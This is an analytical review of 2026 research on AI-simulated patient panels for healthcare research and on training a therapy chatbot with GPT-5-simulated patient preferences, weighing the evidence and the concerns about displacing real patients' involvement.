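*Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research* (Steele, Strachan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that NHS Golden Jubilee announced in 2025, now called Panelyze. It creates a panel of personas that matches census figures for traits such as age, ethnic group and occupation to within 10%. By default, Claude 4.5 writes the personas' backstories, including their lived experience. The research team can edit all of this and choose a type of panel, such as one that focuses on risks. Panelyze then writes a discussion of the team's research proposal, led by a simulated coordinator. GPT-5 then uses the discussion to score the proposal from 0 to 100 against six British standards for public involvement.

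Steele and colleagues report one test, on a proposal for a ten-year heart disease trial. The simulated patients pointed out that clinic visits could cost working people their pay, and that the drug name clopidogrel is less familiar than aspirin. The proposal scored 79 overall but only 68 for governance, mainly because the simulated patients noted that the trial had no patient and public advisory group.

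These comments are useful, and a team that acted on them before meeting real patients would waste less of the patients' time. Steele and colleagues are also right that available, articulate people from majority groups often dominate human panels. But they assume that the personas are a reasonable proxy for real people with the same traits, which they acknowledge still needs testing. In their early comparisons, simulated and real panels agreed on key issues, but each also raised topics that the other missed. They conclude that the two complement each other. A team that used only the simulated panel would therefore miss some of what real patients have to say.

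In *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026) criticize Panelyze from the perspective of three public involvement professionals and one member of the public. They accept that better technology may reduce distortion and bias, but argue that even an accurate chatbot would displace the people involvement is meant to include, and that researchers and patients would learn less from each other. Patients who take part can also gain confidence and meet others with similar experiences. Lammons and colleagues see the absence of some groups from panels as a problem of power, access, trust and resources, which simulating members of those groups doesn't solve.

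They also object that the paper on Panelyze doesn't clearly describe a substantive role for patients or the public in designing or governing the system. NHS Golden Jubilee says the developers consulted involvement experts and people with health problems. But consultation during development doesn't give patients a say in how researchers use the system, and the research team still chooses and edits the personas. One researcher in Kapania and colleagues' study described the problem with this kind of control: "You get to dictate who you're talking to."

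Steele and colleagues intend Panelyze only as a supplement to human panels, but Lammons and colleagues fear that pressure to save money will gradually reduce contact with real people. Neither paper has evidence about whether teams that use simulated panels later consult fewer patients.

Lammons and colleagues offer a checklist for researchers. If a person could answer a question from lived experience, researchers should ask at least one such person. If they plan to use AI-written quotations, they should ask a patient how the patient's own experience relates to the project's questions. They should also be open about where they used AI, get everyone's consent before a bot joins a meeting, and have people review material before sharing it. The checklist supports using AI for captions, translation and other access needs.

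One person is a low minimum, and Lammons and colleagues themselves call it tokenism to treat one person as representative of a diverse group. But even one person can point out that the researchers are asking the wrong question, and people who stay involved can do much more. Understanding Patient Data has published an account by two NHS patients, Stephen and Clive, and an AI ethics specialist, Robin, who have worked together for four years. They have written guidance for developers, examined contracts and reviewed plans for AI in the NHS. They warn against talking at patients instead of with them.

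### Training a therapy chatbot on simulated patients' preferences

Researchers have also used simulated patients to help decide how a chatbot should respond to people in distress. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 124 university students and 211 people from Prolific, all of whom had had a mental health disorder within the past two years. The 335 participants described their diagnoses and treatment, gave their views on AI in therapy, and rated the importance of five qualities, including empathy, active listening and respect for patients' autonomy. Empathy was the top priority for 62.7% of them.

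The researchers turned 150 of the questionnaires into persona prompts, 100 for training and 50 for testing. They then trained the chatbot in five steps:

1. They took 2,379 requests for help from mental health forums on Reddit.
2. Mistral 7B, a small open model, wrote five answers to each request.
3. For each request, GPT-5 played 50 of the training personas, and each persona ranked the five answers on criteria such as empathy and safety.
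4. The researchers gave each answer between 10 points for first place and −10 for last, added up the points, and paired the best answer with the worst.
5. They used these pairs to train models that predict preferences, and then to train Mistral to write answers more like the preferred ones.

This produced almost 119,000 rankings for each criterion, or about 1,190 for each persona. No patient could reasonably do that much work, and many of the requests would be painful to read. The survey participants provided the patient descriptions and the importance ratings, but GPT-5 produced all the rankings that the chatbot learned from. The people who wrote the Reddit posts also contributed, although they had presumably posted to get help from others on the forum.

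GPT-5 tested the chatbot by simulating the other 50 personas and comparing answers to 600 new requests. The version trained on the patients' criteria won 74.1% of its comparisons on overall preference, while the original model won 1.1%. But GPT-5 had also simulated the patients during training, so any consistent mistake it made about patients would have helped the trained chatbot win.

The researchers therefore had clinicians compare the two chatbots' answers without knowing which was which. The clinicians preferred the trained chatbot on every criterion. Excluding ties, GPT-5's overall preference matched that of most clinicians 70.3% of the time, while a single clinician agreed with the majority of the others 65.5% of the time. But GPT-5 chose the trained chatbot every time in these cases, so always choosing that chatbot would also have scored 70.3%. On safety, GPT-5 matched the majority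 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for a single clinician.

The clinicians' preferences are good evidence that training improved the answers, but weak evidence that the personas chose what the people behind them would have chosen, because clinicians are not patients. The researchers got consistent results when they repeated the comparison with people from Prolific, but that comparison was also between chatbots, not between personas and the people they were based on. A more direct check would have the 50 people behind the test personas each judge ten pairs of answers, then compare their choices with their personas' choices.

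Even a perfect match between simulated and real respondents would not settle who should decide which qualities to train the chatbot for. The participants did not rate safety; the researchers added it because they considered it essential. In an earlier test, a version trained only on empathy won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy and 47.8% on safety. A version trained on both won 77.6% and 62.6%. That balance may well be right, but it affects patients, and predicting how they would rank the answers does not give them a say in it.

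The personas also had to rank all five answers and could not reject them all. Their prompts included the participants' views on AI in therapy. If a participant firmly believed that AI should never replace a therapist, their persona could therefore have been given that belief and still been used to help train a chatbot to answer as a therapist.
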